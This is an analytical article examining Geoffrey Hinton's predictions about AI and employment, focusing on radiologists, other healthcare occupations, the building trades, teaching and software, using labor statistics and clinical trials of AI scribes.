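Dhruv Khullar, a physician and health policy researcher at Weill Cornell Medicine, made a similar prediction in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media in *AI助攻醫療前景* (2026). He argued that AI agents would eventually increase demand for American clinicians. He relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when technology makes its use more efficient. His examples are cataract surgery and joint replacement, which became more efficient and then much more common.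 The Jerusalem Post's *AI will not replace the doctor* likewise describes an article claiming that the more medical tasks AI performs, the more medicine people will need.

Demand for the two operations grew as they became more efficient, but these examples don't isolate the effect of price. Both operations also became safer and more effective, so more patients would have wanted them even if they had cost the same. Public or private insurance also pays for most of them, so the outcome again depends on the payer.

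Khullar also cites economists' O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Where one mistake can ruin the result, the steps people still do become more valuable as the other steps improve, and somebody has to watch for errors. This supports the premise that care will still need people, but gives little indication of how many, since one doctor may be able to supervise the work that ten used to do.

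These arguments rest on theory and on older technologies. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare clinics that adopted it at different times, as the call-center study did with support agents, and count both patients treated and hours worked. Counting bills would not be enough, because software that records visits more thoroughly can increase what a clinic charges without anyone receiving more care. Healthcare's recent job growth doesn't settle the question either, since an aging population would have raised employment even without AI. If Hinton is right, clinics where AI saves the most time should be treating so many more patients that they still need all their staff.

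## Which jobs inside healthcare are protected

Healthcare employment can grow while some occupations within it shrink. Suppose a hospital has 900 clinical staff and 100 office staff. If it hires 10% more clinicians and cuts half of its office jobs because AI can do the work, it ends up with 990 clinicians and 50 office workers, and its total staff grows by 4%.

Hinton's claims about mundane intellectual labor and about healthcare apply to many of the same employers. American hospitals, clinics and insurers employ hundreds of thousands of people to book appointments, answer phones, and prepare and chase bills. His main example of job loss, his niece, works for a health service. In Singju Post's transcript, he moves directly from her to doctors with the words "In other jobs, like in healthcare". By healthcare he evidently meant treating patients, not everything a health service does. That reading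 is consistent with his niece's example, whereas *Fortune*'s version, in which the whole industry is safe, conflicts with it.

### The forecast about radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training them, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet.

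The economist Joshua Gans was at the conference and recalls that neither Rich Sutton nor Yoshua Bengio, the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton, objected to the remark. In June 2026, however, Hinton called the occasion "just a lecture at a hospital", and in an older interview quoted on the radiology forum AuntMinnie, he also said he made the remark at a hospital. He may have said it in both places, but the conference version is on video.

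Gans separates Hinton's forecast that AI would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the forecast, but whether the advice was sound also depends on what else radiologists do, who pays them and what the law allows.

If American hospitals had followed the advice and taken no radiology trainees after 2016, hardly any new radiologists would have qualified since about 2021, because training usually takes about five years after medical school. At 1,000 trainees a year, the country would now be short of about 5,000 more radiologists. Instead, hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. But a radiology resident writing in The New Republic described colleagues who shared Hinton's view and were planning their careers around it.

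The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez. The number at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had grown by 55%, to 400, by 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements for radiologists, about a fifth of them more than 60 days old.

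Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's slightly older figure of $520,000 was 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the increase after inflation was closer to 10%.

None of this shows that AI raised the demand for radiologists. Americans have grown older and more of them have insurance, so demand would probably have risen anyway. But AI clearly didn't reduce demand enough to leave radiologists short of work.

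### Why AI reads scans but hasn't replaced the readers

Most radiology programs look for one finding in one type of image, according to Mousa. One program checks a chest CT for lung nodules, another checks it for broken ribs, and a third measures calcium in the heart's arteries. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Hinton said in June that regulators had approved about a hundred systems, but the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 by 2025. Even hundreds of narrow programs are not equivalent to one that can report whatever is wrong on a scan.

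That obstacle may be disappearing. In September 2026, the journal *Science* published a general-purpose medical-imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as 新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports. Even if such a model reads as well as a radiologist, other obstacles remain in the United States:

- Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read.
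- A company that retrains an approved model needs approval again.
- Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, because one flaw could harm a great many patients.
- Nobody is sure who would be responsible when AI misses a cancer.

Most of these are choices made by governments and insurers, so they could change much faster than the number of radiologists can.

Diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, according to Mousa. The rest of their work is harder to eliminate by changing the law. They oversee examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and decide which scan a patient needs. Some carry out procedures guided by live images.

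If AI did all of the diagnosis and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists. They would need the original number again if scans rose by 50% and the other duties grew in step. If AI only made diagnosis five times as fast, hospitals would need about 27% fewer radiologists, and 36% more scans would make up for the loss. Both increases are much smaller than a fivefold rise in demand.

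Individual jobs differ widely from the average, however. Some radiologists do almost nothing but read scans, often from home, so they have few other duties to fall back on. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton explains that he had in mind a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and took a job interpreting scans without ever talking to patients. Hinton assumed he was typical.

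### How Hinton explains the mistake

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in his failed 2016 forecast and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The narrower forecast is easier to defend, but it doesn't justify his advice about training radiologists, because hospitals train them for the whole job.

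According to Stellar Moments, Hinton conceded on *Newsnight* in January 2026 that his timing was off by a factor of two or three. That correction moves the date for AI reading all scans to between 2026 and 2031. That period has already begun, and radiologists are still reading scans.

In June he added the explanation about his former student and the argument about elastic demand. The account from November 2026 is similar, but its only source is the AI-generated article on 新浪财经. In that article, Hinton reportedly said he had overestimated how fast computer vision would improve and underestimated how complicated the job is, since doctors also talk to patients and make clinical judgments.

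Radiologists' jobs may still disappear if Hinton was wrong only about the timing, but many could survive even perfect image-reading software if he misunderstood what the job involves. He seems to believe both explanations are partly right. When the June interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he answered, "I don't know for sure".

Radiologists have a license, a payment rule that requires their signature, and plenty of work besides their main task. A billing clerk in the same hospital may have none of these. Gans argues that we should worry less about other jobs because AI hasn't displaced radiologists, whose main task looked so easy to automate, but their survival is weak evidence that the clerk's job is safe.

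### The shortage of imaging staff

In November 2026, *Fortune* published a commentary that contrasted Hinton's old advice with a shortage of imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. The shortage is of radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images, so the shortage is not direct evidence for or against it.

Jones and his co-author Patrick O'Donnell report that the Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists. Based on a comparison with other places rather than a count of vacancies, that is roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labor market of its size. Employers made only about one hire for every four advertisements over the past year, and about a fifth of the technologists are 55 or older. Both writers run training programs, so they have an interest in publicizing the shortage, but these figures come from the labor-data company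 Lightcast.

If AI makes scans cheaper to read, hospitals will do more of them and need more technologists to take them. Technologists have to position patients, some of them frail or in pain, and AI that interprets images doesn't help much with that.

### Healthcare occupations compared

The table shows AI exposure alongside the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. The exposure percentages are from Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, and the fifths are the groups in the Stanford payroll study.

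| Occupation | AI exposure | Projected change in jobs | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionists | High | −5% | Turns recorded speech into text for people to correct |
| Medical records specialists, including coders | 67% | +7% | Suggests billing codes based on doctors' notes |
| Customer service representatives, all industries | 70% | −5% | Answers simple questions and books appointments |
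| Registered nurses | Middle fifth | +5% | Drafts notes and messages |
| Physicians and surgeons | Varies by specialty | +3% | Drafts notes and helps read scans |
| Home health and personal care aides | Lowest fifth | +17% | Very little of the hands-on care |

Healthcare jobs that are more exposed to AI mostly have lower projected growth, but medical records specialists are an exception. Many of them translate doctors' notes into the standard codes that insurers require. The codes follow published rules, and an insurer's response gives some indication of whether a claim was right. This work is very close to what Hinton means by mundane intellectual labor.

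The Bureau still expects the occupation to grow, presumably because an aging population will generate more records. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the Bureau's projections with observed exposure to AI. In the relationship they found, an occupation with 67% exposure is projected to grow only about four percentage points less over the decade than one with no exposure. If AI can do most of a coder's work by itself, four points is probably far too small a reduction.

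Call handling is less clear-cut than Hinton suggests. He told Big Technology that call-center staff often don't know the right answer because they are "poorly trained and badly paid". His interviewer raised the industry's argument that AI takes the simple requests, such as resetting a password, so staff can spend longer with customers who have harder problems. In a hospital, AI might reschedule an appointment while a person helps someone who can't understand a bill. Longer conversations would save some of the jobs, but if AI handled 70% of calls, saving all of them would require the remaining calls to last more than three times as long as the average call did before.

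Surgery is much better protected. A language model can help a surgeon write up an operation, but it can't halve the time the operation takes. Most surgical robots in use today move only when a surgeon moves them, so they still need a surgeon.

### Trials of AI note-taking

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) tested two of these products at the University of California, Los Angeles. The study randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one product, the other, or neither, and followed them for two months and about 72,000 visits.

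Doctors with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time on notes than those without a scribe. With Microsoft's scribe, the saving was 1.7%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Doctors used Nabla's scribe in only about 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, the scribe cut the time per note in them by nearly a third, but doctors may have picked the visits where they expected it to work best.

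If a doctor writes 20 notes a day and each takes five minutes, a 9.5% saving is nine and a half minutes, or about 2% of an eight-hour day. A clinic could hardly employ fewer doctors because of that, even if demand for care didn't grow. Hinton imagined doctors becoming five times as efficient, so we can learn little from this trial about whether demand would protect their jobs in that case.

Doctors may value the scribes for other reasons. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar et al., 2025) tested a scribe with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin and Illinois. Groups started at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks, so the researchers could compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting. Clinicians reported less exhaustion and disengagement when they had it. If fewer of them quit as a result,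 AI would increase the supply of clinicians without replacing any.

Human scribes, whom some American clinics pay to sit in on visits and type notes, have the most to lose. Many are recent graduates who hope to go to medical school and want experience with patients. Their entry-level job consists almost entirely of the task AI now does. Neither trial was designed to measure what happens to scribes' jobs, because both compared AI with clinicians' usual way of working.

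### AI that acts without a clinician

In most of these uses, a clinician checks what AI has done, but a few systems can give results without that check. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration authorized a program, then called IDx-DR, that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist looking at them. Medicare pays for this kind of test, so its requirement that a physician make the final read in radiology does not apply to all medical images. In Europe, Oxipit received approval in 2022 for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal.

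In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The state temporarily waived some of its rules to allow this. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes others, such as opioid painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may approve later ones alone, and the system passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

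Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for prescription renewals, although AI could speed them up. The change in Utah was permission to use AI for this task. This suggests that part of healthcare's protection is legal, and that a state can remove it one task at a time.

The pilot is also fairly cautious, since the system can only renew a drug that somebody has already decided the patient should take. Renewals take up only part of the working day for doctors, nurses and office staff, so automating every renewal would free some time in many jobs without necessarily eliminating any.

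### Beginners in healthcare

If AI exposure is what hurts beginners, a 23-year-old nursing assistant should be doing better than a 23-year-old billing clerk. The payroll data are consistent with this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people was growing in less exposed occupations, including home health aides, nursing assistants and registered nurses. In the earlier version of their study, young aides were also doing better than older ones.

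These results mix healthcare with every other industry, though. A receptionist at a clinic may be safer than one at a software company, because the clinic is growing. Figures for the wider sector can't show whether this is true, because that sector also includes teachers and officials. We have decent evidence that young care workers are finding jobs, but not much about young medical office staff.

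New nurses have several protections that beginners in office jobs don't. They need a license before they start, and it allows them to do work that software legally can't. Much of that work is physical. Some employers also have to keep a minimum number of nurses. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every five patients on a general medical or surgical ward. A hospital there can use AI to reduce its nurses' paperwork, but it can't then assign each of them ten patients.

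Junior doctors are protected in a different way, by training requirements and public funding. In the United States, they can't practice independently without at least a year of supervised hospital training, called residency, and most specialties require several years. Medicare covers part of the cost, so hospitals don't depend entirely on residents' work to pay for their training. Hospitals would therefore still have some reason to take residents if AI made them less useful. A law firm has no such subsidy if it loses the income from its juniors' contract reviews.

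Residency protects residents' jobs better than their learning. Radiology residents learn by reading scans and having a senior doctor correct their readings. If AI writes the first draft of the report, residents may get less practice at spotting abnormalities themselves, even though there are more training places than ever. This is the problem in Ide's model, where beginners all have jobs but the next generation of experts is less skilled.

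Jones and O'Donnell worry about beginners for a similar reason, writing that AI "may be eliminating the way in". They describe a program at the University of California, San Francisco that trains existing employees as radiologic technologists in 18 months. The university pays the $15,000 cost per trainee, and graduates enter an occupation that has a regional median pay of about $142,000 and doesn't require a bachelor's degree. Employees can move up from starting jobs such as medical assisting or practice coordination. But practice coordination involves a lot of scheduling and paperwork. If AI shrinks that job, the hospital will have fewer employees to train, and the shortage of technologists could get worse.

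### Do only the "very skilled" keep their jobs?

According to Burleigh's headline in *Fortune*, one sector would be safe, "but even then" only for the very skilled. Hinton never said that only highly skilled healthcare workers would keep their jobs. The headline combines two separate remarks. He made the one about skill when answering Bartlett's question about new jobs, and turned to doctors only afterwards.

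It also looks wrong as a claim about healthcare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects home health and personal care aides to gain about 740,000 jobs between 2024 and 2034, more than any other occupation. Aides help people wash, dress, eat and move around, and employers usually ask for no more than a high school diploma. Burleigh's own article mentions care at home and sterilizing surgical equipment as work that AI still can't do.

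Aides are arguably very skilled, since lifting a frightened person out of a bath takes judgment and practice. But the headline doesn't suggest that kind of skill to most readers, and employers don't pay aides like highly skilled workers. Their median pay was about $35,000 in 2024, roughly a sixteenth of the average radiologist's. Medicaid is the largest payer for long-term care at home, so the number of projected jobs that appear will depend on public budgets as well as on how many people need help.

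## Whether healthcare is the only protected sector

Hinton has recommended plumbing since at least 2023, which contradicts the description of healthcare in *Fortune* as the one safe industry. Whether he is right about plumbing, and whether other sectors belong on the list, depends on what protects a job in the first place. There are three main possibilities:

- Demand may grow as the work gets cheaper, as Hinton expects for doctors. This stops helping once AI can do the whole job, or once customers have as much as they want.
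- The work may be physical in ways that machines handle badly. This lasts until robots improve.
- A rule may require a human, or customers may prefer one. This lasts until governments change the rule or people change their minds.

Healthcare jobs have some protection because demand for care can grow if somebody pays for it, much of nursing and surgery is physical, and the law reserves many decisions for licensed staff. Patients' preference for humans is less certain. *Fortune* (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects healthcare to stay human, but Hinton doubted in October 2026 that empathy would remain a human advantage.

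### Plumbing and robots

Web Summit's *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution* describes a 2023 conversation in which Hinton said the jobs that would survive AI for a long time were those where people have to be "very adaptable and physically skilled". He repeated this on Bartlett's podcast in June 2025, calling plumbing "a good bet", according to Legal Cheek (2025). By October 2026 he estimated that plumbing would be protected for about ten years.

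Adaptability probably matters as much as dexterity. Robots have been able to weld car bodies for decades because each car arrives in the same position. A plumber works under a different sink every time, often on old pipes that somebody else has repaired badly. By this reasoning, repair work should stay safe from automation longer than new construction, since a builder can have identical bathrooms made in a factory.

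Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, responded to the plumbing advice by agreeing that AI would take longer to replace people in physical jobs, but he called this "only a temporary thing" (Royle, 2025, *The scientist that helped create AI*). He gave the same reply on Bartlett's podcast. He argued that companies collect more data as they deploy more robots, and that later robots can learn from it. He expects AI to take over more and more work unless research hits a scientific obstacle.

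Hinton and Bengio don't really contradict each other, because ten years is temporary too. A 20-year-old who started an apprenticeship in 2026 would be 30 at the end of the period Hinton estimated, with most of a career still ahead.

How long jobs like plumbing stay protected depends on how fast robots can gather the data Bengio has in mind. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but nobody has recorded a comparable amount of plumbing. Some companies are trying to collect this kind of data. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot. When the robot can't do a chore, a person can control it remotely, which also produces training examples.

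The history of driverless taxis is encouraging for plumbers, at least in the short term. Google began its self-driving car project, which became Waymo, in 2009. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of one metropolitan area. It expanded to several other cities within about five years. If plumbing follows the same path, the work could look safe for a long time and then change quickly.

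Bengio's argument also applies to healthcare. A robot that could work under any sink might also be able to turn a patient in bed, although a mistake with a patient would be more serious. Only the sector's rules and the demand for care would then protect healthcare jobs.

### Building and repair trades

The October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that nonresidential specialty contractors, which include the electricians and plumbers who work on offices, factories and data centers, added 101,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. Their employment grew 3.6%, compared with 2.1% in healthcare. Contractors doing the same trades in people's homes lost 36,000 jobs, or 1.5%.

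Demand can explain this difference, but robots' abilities can't, because pipework in an office isn't much harder for a machine than pipework in a house. Employ America attributed the surprisingly strong construction hiring of January 2026 to the boom in AI investment. AI has therefore helped electricians by creating work on data centers, and those jobs depend on companies continuing to spend.

Workers in a trade that is safe from AI may still face competition from people displaced from other occupations. In October 2026, about 30 million Americans worked in sales and office occupations and 7.8 million in construction and extraction. If AI pushed 5% of the first group into the second, the second group would grow by 19%. Pay in those trades would probably fall, even if robots replaced none of the workers there.

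Repair shops, which fix things like cars and machinery, increased their staff by 0.5% over the year, about the same as the economy as a whole. Repair workers use AI very little. The New York City Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?* (2026) divides each occupation group's share of American conversations with Claude by its share of employment. The ratio is 0.10 for installation and repair, 0.03 for construction, and 8.02 for computer occupations.

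### Teaching

Rules and parents' preferences are the main protection for teaching jobs. Public schools generally have to hire licensed teachers, many places limit class sizes, and parents of young children want an adult in the classroom. Cheaper lessons would not increase the number of children to teach, although some parents might buy more tutoring.

Rules that limit the number of pupils per teacher can protect teachers' jobs from AI but not from falling enrollment. If a school must have one teacher for every 25 pupils, it needs four teachers for 100 pupils, however good the AI tutor is. If only 75 pupils enroll, it needs three.

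Local public schools employed 30,000 fewer people, including bus drivers and cooks, in October 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 0.4%. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because American births have mostly fallen since 2007 and schools have used up the federal pandemic aid that paid for extra staff.

Teaching may still become a better test than nursing of whether rules protect jobs, because AI is already common in education. In the New York City Comptroller's table, the ratio for education is 2.41, compared with 0.43 for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners and 0.07 for healthcare support workers. However, some of the education conversations may come from students.

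### Software

Protection for software jobs depends almost entirely on demand, because the work isn't physical and few rules require a human programmer. If programs become much cheaper, a small business might order one that it couldn't afford before.

So far, employment has fallen in two industries that include software companies. Firms in computer systems design, which write software and manage computer systems for other businesses, lost 26,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, or 1.1%. The information sector, which includes software publishers as well as film studios and phone companies, lost 119,000, or 4.2%. Unemployment was 6.4% among people whose last job was in the information sector, compared with 3.9% for all workers before seasonal adjustment.

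Demand for software may have grown even without lower prices. If AI made the staff of computer systems design firms 10% more productive that year, they would have produced about 9% more even with 1.1% fewer people. If lower prices alone caused that increase, the elasticity of demand would be about 0.9, just below the level needed to keep all the jobs.

These figures have large gaps because they leave out programmers at banks and hospitals, and they also count accountants at software firms. Programmers face a more serious problem because their customers can use AI too. If the small business has a chatbot write its program, demand for software rises but no programmer gets the work.

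### Protection and job growth compared

The next table shows the three kinds of protection alongside job growth from October 2025 to October 2026. The first three columns are rough judgments about the main work in each industry.

| Industry | Would cheaper work raise demand? | Is the work hard for robots? | Do rules or customers require people? | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Partly, if someone pays | Much of it | Often | +2.1% |
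| Nonresidential building trades | Somewhat | Yes | Often, through licensing | +3.6% |
| Residential building trades | Somewhat | Yes | Often, through licensing | −1.5% |
| Local public schools | Little | Partly | Yes | −0.4% |
| Computer systems design | Probably | No | Rarely | −1.1% |
| Legal services | Perhaps | No | For some work | +1.9% |
| Business support, including call centers | Little | No | Rarely | −3.3% |
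| All industries | | | | +0.6% |

Call centers have almost none of these protections, and the industry shrank fastest, as Hinton would expect. But companies also move call centers abroad, so AI may not be the reason.

Hinton told Bartlett that paralegals are "not going to be needed for very long", according to Legal Cheek, but jobs in legal services grew almost as fast as jobs in healthcare. If job growth were enough to show that a sector is protected, law would be protected too. The legal services figure also includes lawyers and secretaries, so paralegal jobs could be disappearing even as the total grows.

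### Healthcare's share of new jobs

Healthcare has about 12% of American payroll jobs but has recently provided a much larger share of job growth. According to revised figures in the January edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), total employment rose by only 181,000 in 2025, while healthcare added an average of 33,000 jobs a month, or about 396,000 over the year. The rest of the economy therefore lost roughly 215,000 jobs.

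That loss was partly the government's doing. Federal employment fell by about 290,000 between January and December 2025, largely because employees had accepted an offer to resign. But private employment outside healthcare and social assistance fell too, according to the New York City Comptroller. (Social assistance includes child care and services for elderly and disabled people.)

Healthcare's share of job growth in 2026 depends on the starting month. In the year to September, healthcare added an average of 31,000 of the 48,000 jobs gained each month, or about 65%. In the year to October, it added 377,000 of 885,000, or 43%. The second share is lower because government employment fell by 153,000 in October 2025, so total employment started from an unusually low point.

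PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the Bureau later removed 78,000 jobs from its September and October figures. If none of those jobs were in healthcare, healthcare's share for the year to October rises to about 47%. Healthcare added 17,000 jobs in November while total employment fell slightly, according to Rainey.

### Why this growth doesn't test Hinton's claim

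Healthcare would probably have grown even without AI. Pringle (2026), in *For jobless Gen Z, healthcare is the place to be*, quotes Nela Richardson, the chief economist of the payroll company ADP, saying that the sector has "an enormous demographic tailwind". An aging population needs more care, which adds jobs. Many health workers are also retiring, but replacing them doesn't increase the total number of jobs.

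Public money also pays for much of the growth. The pandemic contributed too, because nursing homes lost more than 200,000 workers in its first two years and then had to rebuild their staff. They added another 33,000 jobs in the year to October 2026.

AI can do little of the work in child care or home health care. Both involve hands-on care that robots do badly, and most families want a person to do it. Yet home health care added 80,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, an increase of 4.4%, while child care lost 12,000, or 1.1%. Protection from AI was about the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. The likely reasons are that the number of old people is growing faster than the number of small children, and that Medicaid pays for a great deal of home care while most parents pay for child care themselves.

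The low ratios for health workers in the Claude data also suggest that AI hasn't yet changed much of their work. Those data don't cover specialized products such as AI scribes, but scribes have saved doctors little time so far.

### What could slow healthcare hiring

Job growth in healthcare and social assistance has already slowed. Combined employment in the two rose by 2.9% in the year to March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health care and social assistance employment increased by 2.9 percent* (2026). It rose by 2.2% in the year to October.

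Cuts to Medicaid could slow healthcare hiring further. The introduction of Medicare led hospitals to hire more workers, and a loss of insurance could have the opposite effect. In July 2025, President Trump signed a law that the Congressional Budget Office estimated would reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years and leave 10 million more people without insurance by 2034. States have until the start of 2027 to impose the law's work requirements on many adults, so most of the effect on hospitals should come after the period these job figures cover.

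Some hospitals laid off staff in 2026, but American hospitals as a whole employed 126,000 more people in October than a year earlier. Layoffs caused by lost Medicaid income would not show that AI can replace nurses. But a hospital short of money has more reason to look for work that AI could do, starting with billing and scheduling.

In England, healthcare hiring depends heavily on government funding. The National Health Service is free to most patients when they use it, and the government sets its budget. In 2025, the waiting list for hospital treatment stood at more than seven million cases, while about 30,000 doctors competed for some 10,000 specialty training posts across the United Kingdom. Immigration partly explains the competition, since more than half of the applicants had trained abroad, but the country still had far more doctors who wanted these posts than it was willing to pay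 for.

These doctors were licensed to do work that patients badly needed and that AI could not do alone. In the United States, by contrast, hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology, and AI does not explain either situation.

### What would count as a test

A comparison of clinics that adopt AI at different times would be fairest among clinics in one hospital chain with similar patients and the same insurers. The results could point to different kinds of protection.

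| What happens at clinics that adopt AI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Staff treat more patients, and their numbers hold steady | Demand protects the jobs |
| AI saves hardly any time | The work is still too hard for AI, and demand remains untested |
| AI saves time, but patient and staff numbers stay the same | Rules protect the jobs, or managers haven't adjusted yet |
| Staff numbers fall while patient numbers stay the same | The jobs are not protected |

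Researchers would also have to check where any additional patients came from. If the patients had left a nearby clinic, the clinic with AI would keep its staff by taking work from the other one.

Testing whether healthcare is the only protected sector requires comparing sectors with similar growth in demand but different AI use. Healthcare and software are a poor pair, because an aging population raises demand for healthcare much more than for software. Veterinary clinics would be a better match for doctors' offices. Like doctors, vets have licenses, examine patients by hand and read scans, but pet owners pay most of the bills themselves. If both kinds of clinic adopted similar AI and only the doctors' offices kept their staff, insurance and public money would be a likely reason. If the vets kept their staff too, human healthcare would not be the only protected sector.
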